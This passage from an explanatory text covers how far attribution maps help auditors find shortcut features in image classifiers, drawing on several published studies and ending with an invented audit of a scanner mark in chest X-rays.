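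Direct tests require many model evaluations when the auditor can't specify the change in advance. For example, an auditor might want to know whether any combination of 5 per cent changes to ten pixels can alter the output by more than 1 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting this with over 90 per cent sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, even for a network whose output changes no faster than its input. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

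### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection to it. An attribution map could save an auditor the search for shortcuts by pointing to one the auditor didn't suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests how well this works.

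The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For some networks, they added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these moved to the linked class, the network counted as a shortcut network. If fewer than 10 per cent moved, whichever signal and class were tested, it counted as normal.

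The maps were compared using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Unrelated images score close to 0, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Method | Shortcut network's map and the tag | Normal network's map and the tag | Maps of the two networks, no tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
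| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the tag was present, the shortcut networks' maps highlighted it, so a map can support an existing suspicion that a network uses a shortcut. But the normal networks' maps often highlighted the tag too. Across all methods and datasets, the shortcut network's map was at most 0.21 more similar to the tag than the normal network's map. For plain gradients on dogs, it was 0.05 less similar. The 2026 watermark study found similar false alarms.

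Adebayo and colleagues used pictures without the tag to imitate an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, and concluded that the maps did not reliably reveal the shortcut. For three of the methods, however, the two networks' maps were not very similar, so the shortcut may have left some trace. An auditor with only one network couldn't recognise that trace, and the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. Feature leakage could even help the auditor, if the gradient marked the corner where the tag usually appears.

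The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even for someone who knew about it. Blur has no outline, and a heat map that highlights a background doesn't show whether the network responds to what is in the background or to how sharp it is.

In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Among those who didn't know about possible shortcuts, the median rating with SmoothGrad maps was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the network that relied on a shortcut. Without any explanation, both networks got 4. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty network. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a user-defined concept.

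Training-data attribution, which ranks training images by their estimated influence on a prediction, has a similar limitation. When Adebayo and colleagues applied it to pictures with a known signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained the signal if the network relied on it. The ranking can help an auditor trace a shortcut to its source, but the auditor has to start with a picture that contains the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

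*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation in this setting and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

### Maps that look right on networks that fail

Auditors also use maps for reassurance. If a map highlights the lungs, they may expect the network to work at other hospitals. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on chest X-rays.

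In one task, Viviano and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken through the patient from front to back or from back to front. In the training data, 90 per cent of the pneumonia images came from one direction. They reversed this link in the test data, so a network that relied on the direction would do worse than guessing. They trained some networks to ignore everything outside the boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

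One study compared five ways to discourage a network from relying on pixels outside marked boxes. The simplest was to shuffle those pixels during training. ActDiff used the full pictures but penalised differences between the network's activations for a picture and for its shuffled copy. Another method trained a second network to tell these activations apart and trained the first to make them harder to distinguish. GradMask penalised the log-odds gradient outside the boxes, and Right for the Right Reasons penalised the gradient of the summed log-probabilities there.

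They measured the overlap between the most highlighted pixels and the boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages for gradient maps from ten networks per method:

| Training | AUROC | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the link | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Fooling a second network | 0.62 | 0.10 |
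| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, without the link in training or test data | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Networks trained with GradMask produced maps that overlapped the boxes as much as the maps of ordinary networks trained without the link, but they still did no better than guessing. ActDiff networks performed best among those trained with the link, although their maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than those of the ordinary networks. An auditor who ranked the networks by their maps would have preferred GradMask to ActDiff.

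The maps carried some information. The link reduced the overlap for ordinary networks in this task and in a second one, detecting enlarged hearts in pictures from two archives. In the second task, the link lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.70 and the overlap from 0.48 to 0.40. But these are averages over ten networks, and an auditor usually has one network and nothing to compare it with.

A highlight over the lungs can mislead because the scanner or viewing direction affects the whole picture, and a network can identify the scanner from the contrast of the lungs. Highlights outside the lungs can mislead too. Networks trained on pictures with shuffled pixels outside the boxes had no meaningful shapes to learn from there, but their maps still highlighted those areas in test pictures. Viviano and colleagues suggest that this happens because patterns learned inside the boxes also occur elsewhere.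 They caution that they used small datasets and strong correlations, so the relationship between maps and generalisation might be closer in other settings.

### Clustering many maps

Attribution maps have led researchers to unsuspected shortcuts, most famously one for recognising horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image features. Both were trained on the same 9,963 photographs. For some horse pictures, the older classifier's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag.

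Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's horse prediction but hardly affected the deep network's, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from car to horse. The maps had pointed them to the tag, and the edits showed that the older classifier relied on it.

They first noticed the tag in individual maps, but reading thousands of maps takes too long. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps:

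1. Compute a map for every image of a class, and usually shrink the maps to save time.
2. Link each map $h_i$ to the maps most similar to it, for example with the weight $e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$.
3. Use these links to place similar maps close together, and divide them into clusters.
4. Inspect a few images from each cluster.

The horse pictures formed four clusters. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The same shortcut formed two clusters because the tag's position depended on the picture's shape, so an auditor shouldn't assume that each cluster is a separate strategy.

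SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that people had missed when they checked the maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets. Eight versions had only 800 training images each, with eight images in each group that contradicted the shortcut. One dataset consisted of tissue slides from two hospitals with differently coloured stains. In one version of it, 98 per cent of the healthy slides came from one hospital and 98 per cent of the cancer slides from the other. The network was 99 per cent accurate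 on validation slides with the same link between hospital and diagnosis, but only 55 per cent when the two were unrelated.

SpRAy failed on this version because its clusters did not separate the shortcut well enough. It produced usable labels for five of the nine versions, and some of those required extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

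Of the five methods compared for correcting a network that relies on a shortcut, only counterfactual knowledge distillation does not require labels for the shortcut. It alters images until the network's decision changes. An expert then judges whether the class has really changed, and the network is retrained on the images where it has not.

This method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions. On the tissue slides described above, it raised accuracy from 55 to 79 per cent, but it made no difference on the other version of the tissue data. The comparison may favour it, since Bender helped develop the method and a second network trained on balanced data replaced the expert. Most validation sets also had only two images in each of the smallest groups, so choosing the best settings depended partly on luck.

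*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adds two networks to the analysis. A reference network learns the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as the hospital, is roughly balanced. An attribute network learns to predict the attribute. The method divides each map into a grid and ranks the squares by average attribution.

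Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings from the audited, attribute and reference networks. The method uses linear regression to remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever $w$ can predict, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u\mid w},\,r_{v\mid w}\big)$$

A high correlation means the audited network's map resembles the attribute network's map in ways that the reference network's map doesn't explain. The comparison could also reduce false alarms caused by the test image. If all three maps contain the same outline of a watermark, the regression removes much of it.

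Achara and colleagues then clustered the grid squares that contribute to this correlation, together with those that link the audited network to the reference network. They applied the method to five datasets, including chest X-rays and tissue slides, and found several groups with different error rates within a single dataset. As a causal check, they masked the squares associated with the actual task, and accuracy fell substantially. Suppressing the shortcut squares inside the network while strengthening the task squares generally reduced differences in accuracy between groups of people or images. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it can only locate shortcuts that someone already suspects.

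People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a reassuring map from a developer needs independent checks.

### An audit of a scanner mark

A hospital wants to buy a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pictures from portable scanners have a white mark in one corner, and staff use these scanners for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. In this invented example, the network's log-odds are

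$$F=-3+5s+2\min(1,2m)$$

where $s$ is how cloudy the lungs look and $m$ is the brightness of the mark, both from 0 to 1. The auditor doesn't know this formula and has to test the network from outside. One patient's picture has $s=0.4$ and $m=1$. Its log-odds are 1, so the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.73.

The auditor first looks for suspicious features by computing attributions for the log-odds of pneumonia against no pneumonia. The gradient is $(5,0)$, with zero for the mark because the mark's effect levels off at half brightness. Integrated Gradients, with clear lungs and no mark as the baseline, gives 2 to the lungs and 2 to the mark. In a real image, the auditor would add up the signed contributions in each region. The auditor can only suspect the mark at this stage, because the map may simply reflect the test image.

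Next, the auditor replaces the mark with ordinary background. The patient's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so the diagnosis depended on the mark. For another patient, with $s=0.8$, the same edit lowers the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.73. The network used the mark for both patients, but the second would have been classified as having pneumonia without it. The auditor should also replace an unmarked patch of the same size, to check that the editing itself has little effect.

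Adding the mark to unmarked pictures shows how often it could cause a false diagnosis. It changes a negative result to a positive one when $s$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the negative pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, two thirds of them change. Adebayo and colleagues would have classed this network as neither a shortcut network nor a normal one, because two thirds falls between their limits of 85 and 10 per cent. Their tests therefore don't show how well maps reveal moderate reliance of this kind.

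The auditor then trains several control networks with the same architecture on data resampled so that the mark is equally common with and without pneumonia. If removing the mark changes their log-odds by only 0.1 on average, most of the audited network's change of 2 must come from the link between the mark and pneumonia in its training data.

Finally, the auditor counts marks in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of the pneumonia pictures in the training data have the mark, compared with 10 per cent of the others. If the mark were the only evidence, the difference in log-odds between a marked and an unmarked picture would be

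$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx2.6$$

so the network had good reason to learn it. But if the buyer's hospital uses portable scanners for 30 per cent of patients in both groups, the difference there is zero. The network would still add 2 to the log-odds of every marked picture, and would wrongly diagnose pneumonia in some patients only because of the scanner.

Other results would justify other conclusions:

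| Removing the mark changes the audited network | Removing the mark changes the controls | The mark is linked to pneumonia in the training data | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The network learned the mark as a shortcut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network depends on the mark, but the edit or a suppressor effect may explain some of the change |
| Yes | Yes | No | The mark may be a suppressor, or the edit may disturb any network |
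| Yes | No | No | The networks may differ by chance, so the auditor should train more controls |
| No | No | Yes | The network doesn't rely on the mark in these pictures, but may recognise the scanner in another way |
| No | No | No | There is no sign of reliance, and the highlighted mark was probably a false alarm |

If only the controls respond to the mark, the auditor should check how they were trained before drawing any conclusion about the audited network.

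The mark may plausibly be a suppressor. If portable scanners make all pictures paler, a network could use the mark to correct for this. That would be a sensible use, but the network could fail if the hospital moved or removed the mark.

When the mark is linked to pneumonia but editing it has no effect, the auditor should compare the network's errors on pictures from portable and fixed scanners. The scanner may leave traces across the whole picture, as it might in the X-rays that Viviano and colleagues used, and editing one corner wouldn't remove them. Passing the editing test shows only that the network doesn't rely on this mark in the tested pictures.

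### What access each step requires

| Step | Access |
|---|---|
| Compute a gradient map or Integrated Gradients | The network's gradients and some images |
| Cluster maps with SpRAy | Gradients and a large set of images |
| Remove or add the mark | Predicted probabilities and editable images |
| Test whether the mark is linked to the disease | Images with recorded diagnoses and marks |
| Train control networks | Training data, the architecture and training settings, and computing power |
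| Compare maps with a reference and an attribute network | Gradients, training data with attribute labels, and two more trained networks |

An auditor who wants to explain what the network learned needs the training data to test the link, while predicting the network's errors at a new hospital requires data from that hospital.

A hospital that can only send pictures to the network and receive probabilities can still do the editing test and calculate the log-odds from the probabilities. If it receives only diagnoses, it can count how many change but will miss effects too small to change a diagnosis. Without the training data, it can't train control networks, but it can replace other patches of the same size to check whether replacing the mark has an unusually large effect.
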